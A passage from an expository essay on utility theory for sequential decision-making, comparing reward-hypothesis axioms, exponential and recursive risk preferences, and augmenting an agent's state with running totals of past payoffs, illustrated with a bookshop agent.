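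Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, made the assumption an explicit axiom and needed only that one in addition to the four standard ones. Their agent ranks lotteries over finite sequences of steps. Write h·A for the lottery that begins with the sequence h and continues with the lottery A. Memorylessness requires that

h·A ≽ h·B if and only if A ≽ B.

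The result is again a reward and a positive multiplier for each step. If z is a single step and h is what follows it, then

u(z·h) = r(z) + m(z)u(h),

with the empty sequence worth zero.

They find the axiom reasonable because, in a Markov environment, the current state contains everything the agent needs to predict the future, so it should also contain everything the agent needs to compare futures. This is the weakest step in their argument. Money the bookshop has already paid its owner may be no help in predicting next quarter's sales, but it may still affect how much risk the owner wants to take. They acknowledge that some goals are not memoryless, and suggest adding information about the past to the state.

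### What it takes to get a plain sum

Memorylessness allows some odd rankings, such as preferring two worse parts together to two better ones. Suppose the agent gives a clearance sale a reward of 2 and multiplies the value of whatever follows by 0.1, while it gives an ordinary quarter a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. It will then face either a good year, worth 10, or a poor one, worth 5. The sale followed by the good year scores 2 + 1 = 3, while the ordinary quarter followed by the poor year scores 1 + 5 = 6. The agent therefore prefers the second sequence, even though it prefers the sale to the ordinary quarter and the good year to the poor one.

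To exclude this and obtain a plain sum of rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. For any two sequences h₁ and h₂ that end in the same state, it requires that

p(h₁·A) + (1 − p)C ≽ p(h₁·B) + (1 − p)D if and only if p(h₂·A) + (1 − p)C ≽ p(h₂·B) + (1 − p)D.

The past must now be irrelevant even when it is only one branch of a lottery and the other branches differ. Applied to a step z and a future h, the axiom makes the agent indifferent between

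- an even chance of z followed by h, or of nothing, and
- an even chance of z alone, or of h alone.

The first lottery is worth half of (r(z) + m(z)u(h)), and the second is worth half of (r(z) + u(h)). Unless h is worth nothing, an agent is indifferent between them only if m(z) is 1. Lau criticised the discounted sum for this indifference to how good things combine. An agent that maximises a plain sum of rewards has to be indifferent in this way, but an agent that merely ignores its past does not.

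A third, stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, requires that only the starting and final states matter, as in chess. The utility of a sequence is then a number assigned to its last state minus a number assigned to its first.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, used a single condition that covers both memorylessness and additivity. The hypothesis in their title, due to Richard Sutton, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a received reward. Their agent ranks lotteries over histories of observations and actions, and the environment need not be Markov. To the four standard axioms they add temporal γ-indifference, named after their symbol for the multiplier, which is written m here to match the formulas above:

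[1/(1 + m(z))](z·A) + [m(z)/(1 + m(z))]B ∼ [1/(1 + m(z))](z·B) + [m(z)/(1 + m(z))]A,

where ∼ means "exactly as good as". The condition fixes how much a preference for A over B shrinks when the step z comes before both. If B is the empty history, it reduces to u(z·A) = r(z) + m(z)u(A).

Bowling and colleagues proved that the condition is equivalent to additivity if m is always 1, and to memorylessness if m can take any positive value. In their main theorem, m lies between 0 and 1 and can vary from step to step. A constant m below 1 gives the usual discounted sum.

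### How much the multiplier can vary

Pitis uses an example to show why a constant discount factor is restrictive. An agent walks along a cliff on a high, middle or low path, and can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back. Pitis assigns values of 50, 0 and 100 to staying forever on the high, middle and low paths. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that correctly value the agent's best routes give −30 for staying on the high path forever and −20 for staying on the middle one, which reverses their order. The same reversal occurs with every constant factor below 1. The reward is then the only number that can be adjusted for each path, and it must account both for delaying the jump by one step and for never jumping. A variable multiplier gives each path a second adjustable number.

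An agent that always acts optimally can ignore its past. For any constant factor β below 1, Pitis defines a reward as the optimal utility of the current action minus β times the expected optimal utility of the next state. The best policy is then the same under both objectives. But the designer has to know the optimal utilities to write down this reward, and as the cliff example shows, the objective may still rank two imperfect policies in the wrong order, which matters for any agent that is still learning.

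Pitis credits two economists, Richard Meyer in 1976 and Epstein in 1983, with deriving the same recursion earlier. Both concluded that the multiplier can't exceed 1, because they assumed that the agent can rank every conceivable sequence and that utility is bounded. If a step had a multiplier above 1, repeating it often enough before some valued future would push utility past any bound. Pitis replies that an agent has no need to rank sequences that cannot happen, such as a chess game in which a player keeps repeating the same opening move. He allows multipliers above 1 as long as they don't prevent discounting in the long run.

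### Exponential utility

The most useful case for separating attitudes to risk and time is exponential utility. Let S be the agent's profit so far and X its remaining profit, with no discounting. Then

−exp[−k(S + X)] = exp(−kS) × (−exp[−kX]).

The past appears only as a positive factor that multiplies every option's expected utility, so it cancels when the agent compares options. The agent's coefficient of absolute risk aversion, k, sets how cautious it is about gambles over a given amount of money.

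In the earlier choice between a school order worth 4 and a stall that brings 1 or 9 with equal chance, the agent with a logarithmic attitude to risk switched to the stall once its past profit exceeded 3.5. An exponential agent with k = 0.2 values the stall at a sure 3.55, so it takes the order whatever its past profit. With k = 0.1, it values the stall at 4.22 and always chooses the stall. Its choice changes from the stall to the order at a k of about 0.13. A designer can therefore adjust an expected-utility agent's risk aversion by changing k, and the agent will still ignore its past.

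The formula also works if the agent dislikes uneven profit. The designer can choose any u, have the agent rank sure streams by the sum of u(cₜ), and apply the exponential to that sum. Then u determines the agent's attitude to unevenness, and k makes it more cautious about lotteries without changing how it ranks sure streams. This agent keeps to its plans, doesn't care when news arrives and needs no record of past consumption. The exponential without discounting therefore has all three properties that, according to Kubler and colleagues, no existing model combines.

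No other kind of curve has this property. If the agent applies a smooth increasing function f to the sum, it can ignore its past only if

f(S + X) = a(S) + b(S)f(X).

Differentiating with respect to X gives f′(S + X) = b(S)f′(X). Adding S must therefore change the slope of f by the same factor at every X, which happens only if f is a straight line or an exponential.

This bears directly on Lau's objective with power functions. Unless σ is 1, his curve is a power of the discounted sum, so the agent can ignore its past only when σ equals ρ. When σ is 1, however, the sum consists of logarithms, and applying a power function to the constancy equivalent amounts to applying an exponential to the sum. For two periods without discounting and with ρ = 3, the objective becomes

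−½E[1/(c₀c₁)].

A past profit of 10 divides every option's expected utility by 10, so it doesn't change how the agent ranks them. The agent values the stall at 1.8 after any history. When σ is 1, a designer can therefore use Lau's method and choose ρ freely without making the agent's choices depend on its past.

This version also avoids a drawback of the exponential applied to money. With k = 0.2, the bookshop agent chooses the order over the stall. If both were a tenth of the size, it would value the stall at 0.48 and the order at 0.4, and would choose the stall. The designer therefore has to know how large the stakes are before choosing k. The agent with σ = 1 and ρ = 3 responds to proportions, so it makes the same choice at either scale.

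### Caution about risk as a Markov reward

Exponential utility fits the form that the reinforcement-learning papers derived. Adding 1 to the utility, so that an empty history is worth zero, gives

1 − exp[−k(c + X)] = (1 − exp[−kc]) + exp[−kc](1 − exp[−kX]).

The reward for earning c is 1 − exp(−kc), and the multiplier on the value of what follows is exp(−kc). With k = 0.2, the multiplier is 0.37 after a profit of 5 and 2.72 after a loss of 5. A loss-making quarter therefore needs a multiplier above 1. Pitis allows this, as do Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, but the main theorem of Bowling and colleagues does not.

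Bowling and colleagues present risk-sensitive goals as a challenge to the reward hypothesis. Their example is an agent that maximises its average total reward minus a penalty for variance. It first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. The second policy is better when the penalty is above 2 per unit of variance, and the agent can follow it only by remembering its first reward.

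They attribute the problem to their fifth axiom and propose adding the past to the state. But the variance penalty also violates independence. The agent prefers a sure 2 to a sure 1, yet it prefers a sure 1 to an even chance of 2 or 1. No expected value can represent that ranking, even if the state includes past rewards. The example therefore shows a problem with penalising variance, not with risk aversion in general.

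### What discounting does to exponential utility

With discounting, the objective is

E[−exp(−k Σ βᵗcₜ)].

In period t the past is again a common factor. What remains is

Eₜ[−exp(−kβᵗXₜ)], where Xₜ = cₜ + βcₜ₊₁ + β²cₜ₊₂ + …

The coefficient on the remaining payoffs is now k times β to the power t, so the agent becomes less cautious over time. If k = 0.2, β = 0.95, and the bookshop stays open for many years with the same order and stall on offer each quarter, the agent takes the order up to quarter 8 and the stall from quarter 9. By quarter 40 it values the stall at 4.8, close to the average takings of 5.

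The exponential agent becomes less cautious over time, whatever it has earned. It evaluates every gamble as it would have in quarter 0, when discounting made distant payoffs look small, and it is almost risk-neutral towards small gambles. It foresees this change and keeps to its plan. Its preferences are history-independent but not stationary, because they depend on the date. This objective is therefore unsuitable for a designer who wants a steady level of caution from an agent that runs for years.

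The designer could remove the discount. This works for a life of limited length, but over an endless life total profit can grow without limit, and every life in which it does has the same utility.

Resetting k to its original value each quarter would bring back the restarting agent. In quarter 0 it would plan to take the stall in quarter 9, but then take the order when that quarter came.

A more limited incompatibility holds. Suppose the agent ranks sure streams by a discounted sum with β below 1, maximises expected utility over lives, and ranks its remaining plans the same way after every history and at every date. History independence requires lifetime utility to be a linear or exponential function of the discounted sum. The exponential is ruled out because its coefficient shrinks by a factor of β each period, which would make the ranking depend on the date. The agent must therefore maximise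 the expected discounted sum, in which one curve determines its attitudes to both risk and variation over time. A designer who wants a separate attitude to risk has to give up one of these conditions.

### Recursive preferences that respect dominance

Giving up expected utility over lives makes it possible to keep k fixed. The agent then values its future by the recursion

Vₜ = u(cₜ) + βμₜ(Vₜ₊₁), with μₜ(V) = −(1/k) log Eₜ[exp(−kV)].

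Economists call this objective risk-sensitive. Stanca calls it Hansen–Sargent multiplier preferences and lists it as the version of the Kreps–Porteus theory with an exponential attitude to risk. The discounted exponential over whole lives satisfies the same recursion with kβᵗ⁺¹ in place of k, so the two objectives are the same when β is 1.

When β is below 1, a fixed k makes the agent care about when it learns an outcome. Suppose k = 0.2, β = 0.9 and u(c) = c, and the agent receives a payment of 4 now and then 1 or 9 with equal chance. It values these payments at 7.30 if it learns the outcome before the first payment, and at 7.19 if it learns only when the second arrives. When it learns early, it discounts the gap between the outcomes from 8 to 7.2 before applying its attitude to risk.

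The exponential does remove another defect, which is that many recursive agents will choose a plan that is worse whatever happens. One plan might pay 4 in quarter 0 and then 1 or 9 in quarter 1, depending on a toss, while a second pays nothing in quarter 0 and then 4.5 or 12.5 on the same toss. The recursive agent that added up its payments and had a logarithmic attitude to risk would choose the second plan, although it pays 0.5 less in total on either result, because the agent sees less risk when the 4 is moved to after the toss.

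An agent with exponential utility, k = 0.2 and no discounting values the plans at 7.55 and 7.05 and chooses the first. Adding a sure amount to every outcome raises the agent's certainty equivalent by that amount, a property economists call translation invariance, so it makes no difference whether the 4 comes before or after the toss.

Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017), in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, gave utility representations for all recursive preferences over an infinite horizon that are also monotone, meaning that the agent never chooses a plan that is worse in every state. Marinacci and colleagues credit them with showing that the certainty equivalent in the recursion must be translation invariant. The monotone class includes risk-sensitive preferences and Uzawa–Epstein preferences. The latter follow

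Vₜ = u(cₜ) + b(cₜ)Eₜ[Vₜ₊₁],

which is the expected-utility form derived at the start, with the same functions in every period.

Bommier and colleagues found that the class excludes several models that Epstein and Zin and the economist Philippe Weil had proposed. It does include the Epstein–Zin case with ψ = 1. Taking logarithms of the formula in that case gives the risk-sensitive recursion, with (1 − β)log c as the period's utility and k = γ − 1.

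A monotone agent may still pay for early news. Monotonicity compares two plans state by state, and in the formal models, news is early if a payoff depends on an earlier toss and late if it depends on a later one. A payoff that depends on today's toss is higher in some states and lower in others than one that depends on tomorrow's, so neither plan is worse in every state. The risk-sensitive agent above is monotone and would still give up about 0.11 of its first payment for early news.

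The condition also affects behaviour. Bommier and Le Grand (2019), in *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings*, studied agents with uncertain incomes and known interest rates. If these agents have monotone recursive preferences, greater risk aversion always leads them to save more, even when they cannot borrow freely.

Marinacci and colleagues show that monotone recursive preferences have a whole-life form as well as a recursive one. Their setting is ambiguity, in which the agent does not know the odds. The whole-life form applies a certainty equivalent I₀ to the discounted utility of the entire life, and I₀ is translation invariant too. Because past utility is a known amount, it satisfies

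I₀(past + future) = past + I₀(future),

and the past drops out by subtraction. The same preferences therefore have both a full-life and a remaining-life description, though the full-life one is not always an expected utility. Marinacci and colleagues also give the equation that must link the two descriptions for the agent to keep to its plans. When both certainty equivalents are ordinary averages, it reduces to the rule that today's average of tomorrow's averages is today's overall average.

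### Four objectives compared

The table assumes a discount factor below 1. A risk attitude counts as separate if the designer can change it without changing how the agent ranks streams that involve no risk.

| Objective | Expected utility over whole lives | History independence | Stationarity | Separate risk attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exponential of the discounted sum | Yes | Yes | No, caution fades with age | Yes |
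| Epstein–Zin | Only if γ = 1/ψ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lau, with power functions | Yes | Only if σ = ρ or σ = 1 | Only if σ = ρ | Yes |

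## Storing the relevant past as part of the state

An agent with Lau's objective usually needs to know its past to rank its remaining options, but a short summary is enough. The bookshop agent that maximises the expected square root of the year's profit has to remember only its profit so far. With power functions, an agent with Lau's objective also needs to remember only one number. If the agent includes that number in its state, it can solve its problem backwards, one period at a time.

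### One number for the past

With power functions, and with σ and ρ different from 1, the objective is

E[ (1/(1−ρ)) (Σ βᵗcₜ^(1−σ))^((1−ρ)/(1−σ)) ].

The past enters only through the terms of the sum that the agent has already collected. Let Aₜ be the total of those terms at the start of period t. It begins at zero, and each period adds one term:

Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ + βᵗcₜ^(1−σ).

Apart from the constant factor 1 − σ, this is the running discounted sum of the agent's period utilities. When the life is over, its score depends on the final total alone:

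J_T₊₁(A) = (1/(1−ρ)) A^((1−ρ)/(1−σ)).

In every earlier period, the agent picks the action that leads to the highest expected value one period later. With s for the physical state, the value is

Jₜ(s, A) = max E[Jₜ₊₁(s′, A + βᵗcₜ^(1−σ))].

The maximum is over the actions available in s, and the expectation is over the next state s′ and the consumption cₜ. This is a Bellman equation, which defines a state's value through the values of the states that can follow it. Here the augmented state consists of s, A and the date. Solving the equation gives the plan that is best under the full-life objective, because averaging one period at a time gives the same result as averaging once over whole lives.

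Lau writes that his objective "is not recursive" and considers this inevitable because the agent cares about its life as a whole. He is right if the value of a plan may depend only on future consumption, but the objective is recursive if that value may also depend on A.

The total leaves out most of the history. With σ = ½ and no discounting, A is the sum of the square roots of past profits. A shop that earned 16 and then 0, one that earned 9 and then 1, and one that earned 4 and then 4 all have A = 4. If the three shops now have the same stock and face the same market, they rank their remaining options identically.

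The agent needs the date because βᵗ depends on it, and because it has to know how many periods remain. It can deal with the discounting by storing Zₜ = Aₜ/βᵗ instead, which it updates by

Zₜ₊₁ = (Zₜ + cₜ^(1−σ))/β.

With power functions, the date then only multiplies the value of every option by the same positive factor, so an agent with an endless life could ignore it. When σ is below 1, Z grows even in periods when the agent receives nothing, because later periods count for less when valued from the start of life.

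### A gamble that pays only with a memory

Giving an agent a memory of its past can change even its first choice, when it has nothing yet to remember. Suppose the bookshop agent adds up its profits without discounting and has a logarithmic attitude to risk. In quarter 0 it chooses between a sure profit of 3 and an equal chance of 0 or 8. In quarter 1, its last, it chooses between the school order, which pays a sure 4, and the stall, which has an equal chance of paying 1 or 9.

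The agent starts with quarter 1 and finds the better option for each total it might have by then.

| Total after quarter 0 | Value of the order | Value of the stall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | log 4 = 1.386 | ½ log(1 × 9) = 1.099 | order |
| 3 | log 7 = 1.946 | ½ log(4 × 12) = 1.936 | order |
| 8 | log 12 = 2.485 | ½ log(9 × 17) = 2.515 | stall |

The choice changes between 3 and 8, which matches the switch point of 3.5 found earlier. In quarter 0, the sure 3 is worth 1.946 and the gamble is worth ½(1.386 + 2.515) = 1.951. The agent therefore gambles in quarter 0, and gambles again only if it wins the 8. This plan is as good as a sure total of 7.03, while the two sure payments give 7.

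Now suppose that in quarter 1 the agent knows which option it took in quarter 0 but not how much it earned. If it gambled, it has to make the same second choice whether it won or lost. The best plan is now to take the sure 3 and then the order, which pays a sure 4. That plan is worth 1.946. Taking the sure 3 and then the stall is worth 1.936, as is gambling and then taking the order. Gambling and then taking the stall is worth 1.807.

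The first gamble is attractive only because the agent can accept more risk after a win. If it gambles expecting to remember, but then loses its record and takes the order, its prospects at the start were worth only 6.93.

To carry out its plan, the agent needs to store only one bit, which records whether its total is above 3.5. This works only because the designer knows exactly what the agent will be offered in quarter 1. Different offers would move the switch point, and the agent would then need the total itself.

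### The smallest sufficient memory

Designers usually choose by hand what an agent should store. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives what to store from the agent's preferences when the agent's life has a finite number of periods.

In his model the agent chooses its consumption, and the physical state follows a random process it cannot influence. Anything the agent can change, such as its wealth or the stock in its shop, has to go into the stored part of the state. The agent ranks pairs (h, f), where h is a history and f is a plan for the remaining periods. It can compare pairs with different histories, such as taking the school order after a good year and taking it after a bad one, though it will never face that choice.

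Haskell uses six axioms. Axioms 1 and 2 are weak order and continuity, applied to history-plan pairs. Axiom 3 is dynamic consistency. If plan f will be at least as good as plan g in every possible next state, given the agent's history including the consumption just added, then the agent must not prefer g now. Chew and Epstein's recursivity axiom also compared plans one period later, but it left out that history. Axiom 4, terminal compatibility, requires the ranking in the last period to agree with a given value for each complete life.

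Axiom 5, compensated consumption monotonicity, compares two levels of current consumption, c and a smaller c′. Suppose that, whatever the next state, the agent will find having consumed c and following plan f exactly as good as having consumed c′ and following plan g. Today, it must then strictly prefer c followed by f to c′ followed by g. The axiom is called "compensated" because consuming more today can raise the agent's standards tomorrow through habit, and the axiom applies only when f makes up for that.

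Under Axiom 6, weak separability, how much the agent consumes now must not affect how it ranks uncertain futures, when each future is described by the utility it would bring in each possible next state.

With these axioms, and a technical condition that every uncertain future has an equally good sure one, utility follows the rule

Uₜ(h, (c, f)) = Wₜ(h, c, Mₜ(h, Uₜ₊₁)).

Here W is the time aggregator and M, which Haskell calls the risk aggregator, is a certainty equivalent. Both may depend on the history.

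So far the agent still carries its whole history, which gets longer every period. Haskell shortens it by merging histories that the agent's preferences never tell apart. Two histories h and h′ merge if

- they end in the same physical state,
- the agent finds (h, f) exactly as good as (h′, f) for every plan f, and
- they still merge after the same consumption and the same next state are added to both.

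Because of the last condition, the agent can update its summary without going back to the original history.

No sufficient summary can contain less information than the one Haskell's procedure produces. A sufficient summary must identify the physical state, let the agent compute the utility of every plan, and be updatable from one period to the next. If two histories have the same sufficient summary, every plan has the same utility after both, and their summaries remain equal when both histories are extended in the same way. Haskell's procedure therefore merges those histories too.

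He also proves that the best policy based on this summary is as good as any policy based on the full history, as long as some continuity conditions hold and the agent's available options depend only on the summary. If a supplier refuses credit to any shop that has ever paid late, the agent also has to store whether the shop has ever paid late, even if the agent's preferences don't depend on it.

For Lau's objective with power functions, the procedure recovers the running total. Suppose the agent compares histories by full-life utility. The same sure plan then has different constancy equivalents after two histories with different totals, so the procedure cannot merge them. If the histories share the same total, date and physical state, no plan can distinguish them.

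The smallest memory depends, however, on how the agent compares different pasts. If it uses a discounted sum over its whole life, a profitable past makes the life better, so histories with different past totals stay separate, but they all merge if the sum covers only the remaining life. The agent makes the same choices in both cases, and because it never chooses its past, an observer cannot tell from its behaviour which comparison is correct. Haskell therefore states his result for a fixed choice of utilities. A designer who only wants the right choices can merge any histories after which the agent ranks its remaining plans the same way, even if one history was better than the other.

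### Testing Lau's objective against the axioms

Haskell does not discuss Lau's objective. What follows is a derivation from his definitions, which somebody should check before relying on it.

Let Uₜ(h, f) be expected full-life utility, given history h and plan f. Today's value is then the average of tomorrow's values:

Uₜ(h, (c, f)) = E[Uₜ₊₁].

This fits Haskell's rule with W(h, c, V) = V and the ordinary expectation as the risk aggregator. Current consumption joins the history and affects the score at the end of life, so W has no separate term for it. When ρ is 1 or more, consumption also needs a positive minimum to keep every score finite.

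The objective nevertheless fails Axiom 5. Suppose the bookshop agent has logarithmic utility over its total profit and can earn either 9 now and 1 next quarter, or 4 now and 6 next quarter. Next quarter it will be indifferent between having earned 9 with 1 to come and having earned 4 with 6 to come, because both total 10. Axiom 5 then requires it to prefer the first stream today, because 9 is more than 4, but it is indifferent today too. Under the axiom, current consumption adds to tomorrow's utility, but tomorrow's full-life utility already includes that consumption.

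Haskell's theorem that the axioms imply the recursive rule therefore does not cover this version of the objective. His results in the other direction still apply. A designer can start with an augmented state and a pair of aggregators, which together define a set of preferences, and solve the Bellman equation to find the best policy under those preferences. The running-total method does not depend on Axiom 5.

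The failure also seems to be about how the agent compares pasts, and to have no effect on its choices. Suppose the designer subtracts from the agent's utility a small number ε times the discounted sum of its past period utilities. After any given history, this lowers the utility of every plan by the same amount, so the agent chooses as before. But the time aggregator becomes

W(h, c, V) = V + εβᵗu(c),

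which rises with current consumption. In the example, next quarter's utilities are now log 10 − 9ε and log 10 − 4ε. They are no longer equal, so Axiom 5 makes no demand on the pair. All six axioms then appear to hold, and the agent still has to store only the running total.

A more obvious repair is to measure next quarter's utility by next quarter's profit alone. This satisfies Axiom 5 but violates Axiom 6, because the agent would prefer the stall after earning 10 this quarter and the order after earning nothing.

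Haskell also gives conditions for splitting the stored memory into beliefs, which affect the risk aggregator, and tastes, which affect the time aggregator. For example, an agent's current estimate of the chance of a recession is a belief, and a habit is a taste. One condition is that every difference in memory affects at least one aggregator. The running total violates this condition because neither V nor the expectation depends on the past before the final score. This supports treating a full-life objective as a way for the past to matter that is separate from changes in beliefs and tastes.

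### Habits and memories

An agent with habits has to store its current standard. Haskell's simplest example represents it by a habit stock z, with

W(z, c, V) = u(c − z) + βV

zₜ₊₁ = αzₜ + (1 − α)cₜ.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the standard adjusts. The agent can forget its individual past profits, because its later preferences depend on them only through z.

A habit usually makes the agent respond to past success in the opposite way from Lau's total. For example, an agent with logarithmic utility and no past values the stall that pays 1 or 9 at a sure 3. With a habit stock of 0.9, it applies the logarithm to the payoffs minus the habit, 0.1 and 8.1, and values the stall at 0.9 + √(0.1 × 8.1) = 1.8. The full-life agent with 10 already earned values it at 4.46. The habit agent becomes more cautious because it is close to falling short of its standard, whereas past profit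 gives the full-life agent a cushion.

Selden (2014), in *Habit Formation and Risk Preference Dependence*, points out that past consumption in these models both makes later consumption more valuable at the margin and changes the agent's attitude to later gambles. The standard model, which George Constantinides extended to risky choices in 1990 to explain the equity premium, uses one parameter for both effects. Selden gives each effect its own parameter and finds that the two effects can push demand for a risky asset in opposite directions.

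An agent with both habits and Lau's objective would have to store its habit stock, which it needs to calculate the current period's utility, and a running total of the utility it has collected so far. If σ equals ρ, it doesn't need the total.

Memories can also be valuable in themselves. In *Time for Memorable Consumption*, Minardi and Savochkin (2019) describe an agent that gets utility each period from what it consumes and from remembering what it consumed before. Its taste for current consumption does not change. In a special case suited to dynamic programming, the memory is a single stock m, which the agent updates from its previous value and current consumption:

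mₜ = ψ(mₜ₋₁, cₜ).

When they applied this to saving, they found that an agent with a large stock of memories consumes less and lets the stock run down. In habit models, by contrast, a large habit stock tends to go with high consumption.

What an agent has to store depends on what it finds memorable. Under the peak–end rule from psychology, people judge a long experience by its most intense moment and its last one, so an agent that follows this rule has to store the highest value so far and the latest one. Minardi and Savochkin also give an old example of a mother with one treat and two children. If her son had a treat yesterday, she gives this one to her daughter; otherwise she doesn't mind which child gets it. Her summary of the past has to record what she did, because she can't work out whose turn it is from the size of yesterday's treat. A designer who wants an agent's past actions to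 matter in their own right would have to store them in the same way.

Habits and memories usually fade. Unlike the fading weights on past profit considered earlier, this fading does not make the agent abandon its plans, because its ranking of whole lives accounts for it from the start.

Some ways of fading require the agent to store more than one number. Li, Riedel and Yang (2022), in *Optimal Consumption for Recursive Preferences with Local Substitution*, combine recursive utility with a "level of satisfaction", a weighted sum of past consumption. They do so because consumption at two nearby moments should be nearly interchangeable, and it is not when utility depends only on the current rate of consumption. Li and Riedel (2024), in *Optimal Consumption for Recursive Preferences with Local Substitution under Risk*, extend the model to uncertain markets. In both models, the weight can depend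 on the date of the consumption and the date at which the agent looks back. If the weight is the product of one factor for each date, as with exponential fading, the agent can update a single number. With a more general weight, two purchases may fade at different rates, and the agent may have to record them separately.

### Running totals in risk-averse control

Engineers and reinforcement-learning researchers add running totals to the state when they want a machine to avoid bad outcomes. One popular measure is conditional value at risk, the average result in the worst share of cases, such as the worst tenth of years. For a total reward X and a worst share p, it equals the highest value, over all thresholds b, of

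b − (1/p) E[max(b − X, 0)].

For a fixed b, the agent wants the smallest average shortfall below b. This is an expected-utility problem in which the curve bends at b, so the agent needs its total so far. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes the solution that Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott proposed in 2011. They added to the state a number z that tracks the accumulated reward, with the update

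z′ = (z + r)/γ,

where r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. This is the update for Z derived above, with r in place of cₜ^(1−σ). A search over b then completes the solution. The agent has to keep the b it chose at the start. If it worked out the worst tenth afresh in each period, it could abandon its plan, as the restarting agent did.

Lau's objective is even closer to a problem that Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder studied in 2014. Pires and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* that Bäuerle and Rieder augmented the state to maximise the expected value of any continuous, increasing function of total reward. The power form is one of those problems if the reward is the period utility u(c). The idea behind the Bellman equation above had therefore been published in the control literature by 2014, six years after Lau's working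 paper.

Pires and colleagues use a "stock" that carries past reward forward. For each combination of state and stock, their method computes the whole probability distribution of future reward, instead of the single expected value that an ordinary Bellman equation computes. It can therefore handle objectives that depend on the shape of the distribution. *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (2025) also solves objectives defined on the distribution of accumulated reward, using dynamic programming on a larger, "lifted" decision process. The variance penalty discussed earlier is one such objective, and no expected value can represent it, even with a running total.

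Other goals require different summaries of the past. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) adds a target level to the state and checks at the end whether the target is still at or above zero. In *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021), the aim is to limit the worst single cost, so the state includes the highest cost so far. Similarly, a bookshop agent with Lau's objective, which scores a year by its worst quarter, has to store its lowest quarterly profit so far but doesn't need to store the total.

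*Risk-averse autonomous systems*, a 2021 survey, lists methods that use augmented states for quantile-based measures and for expected utility with non-exponential utility functions. This is consistent with the earlier result that past payoffs cancel when utility is exponential.

### What the larger state costs

An agent needs almost no computation to keep a running total, since it adds one term each period. Working out its policy takes much more, because it has to compute a value for every total it might reach.

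Storing the total still requires far fewer states than storing the full history. If weekly profit is a whole number from 0 to 10, a year can produce about 10⁵⁴ different sequences of profits but only 521 different totals. Many sequences share a total because the payoffs are whole numbers and the agent doesn't discount them. With discounting or a curved utility function, far fewer histories share exactly the same total, so the agent has to round.

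*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) considers costs between 0 and 1 per period, so the total by period t lies between 0 and t. If the agent rounds this total to the nearest 0.01, over 52 periods it has to evaluate about 133,000 combinations of date and total for every physical state, compared with 52 dates if it could ignore the past. For a fixed rounding step, the work grows with the square of the number of periods instead of in proportion to it. Adding a habit stock with 100 possible levels would multiply the 133,000 by 100. The computation is easy for a small shop, but it may be infeasible without approximation for an agent that already has millions of physical states.

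Rounding does the most harm when the total is small. If the agent rounds after each of the 52 periods, its final total can be off by up to 0.26. With a square-root score, an error that large would shift the score by about 0.51 when the true total is zero, but only 0.03 when it is 25. The designer can therefore use a fine grid for low totals and a coarse one for high totals.

The full-life objective is also hard to learn, because its Bellman equation gives no reward until the end of life. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* lists such sparse rewards among the practical problems of training with conditional value at risk, and notes that researchers often respond by capping the reward or adjusting the course of training. In the bookshop case, the designer can give the agent its score as it accumulates. An agent that maximises the square root of total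 profit would get a reward of 10 for its first 100 of profit and √200 − √100, about 4.1, for its next 100. The rewards add up to the final score, and each depends only on total profit before and after the gain. The full-life objective is therefore an ordinary sum of Markov rewards on the augmented state, and standard learning methods apply.

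## Arguments for and against counting the past

An agent can keep to its plans with either kind of objective, and an agent with Lau's objective usually needs to store only a short summary of its past. Whether the past should count therefore depends on other arguments. Most of these are about whether it is reasonable for an agent to base its choices on a past it cannot change.

### What the agent has forgotten

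Lau's charge of amnesia rests on three premises:

1. In period 0, the agent cares how its consumption compares with what comes later, because it would trade some of one for some of the other.
2. Its tastes do not change between period 0 and period 1.
3. Its objective in period 1 leaves out its consumption in period 0.

Lau concludes that the agent has either forgotten its past or contradicted itself.

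All three premises are true of an Epstein–Zin agent. Suppose the bookshop agent uses the aggregator W(c, V) = (½√c + ½√V)². It can earn 64 in quarter 0 and have a future worth 16, or give up 15 of the 64 for a future worth 25. It is indifferent because (4 + 2)² and (3.5 + 2.5)² both equal 36. If it earned only 16 in quarter 0, it would refuse the same exchange, which would lower the plan's value from 16 to 9. So the agent does care about the balance between present and future.

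However, the agent's ranking of possible futures never depended on its quarter-0 profit. By quarter 1 it has lost only the rate at which it would trade quarter-0 profit for a better future, and that trade is no longer possible. It can no longer tell whether giving up the 15 was worthwhile, but knowing wouldn't change what it does next.

Lau accepts that the discounted sum can drop its past terms, because they don't affect how the agent ranks its remaining plans. Leaving out the past doesn't affect the Epstein–Zin agent's ranking either, so he should accept it there too. The amnesia argument therefore succeeds only against the restarting agent.

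Lau also gives a more direct reason for counting the past. A low payoff after a prosperous past makes a life uneven, he argues, so an agent with a poor past should be more willing than one with a rich past to accept a modest but safe future. His own formula supports this for some agents only. With power functions, and with consumption in all other periods certain, the agent's relative risk aversion towards a small gamble on one period's consumption works out as

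σ + (ρ − σ)s,

where s is that period's share of the lifetime sum Σ βᵗcₜ^(1−σ). When σ is below 1, a richer past makes the present period's share smaller, so risk aversion moves towards σ. When σ is above 1, c^(1−σ) falls as consumption rises, so a richer past makes the share larger and risk aversion moves towards ρ. The effect of a richer past is therefore as follows.

| | σ below 1 | σ above 1 |
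|---|---|---|
| ρ greater than σ | less cautious | more cautious |
| ρ smaller than σ | more cautious | less cautious |

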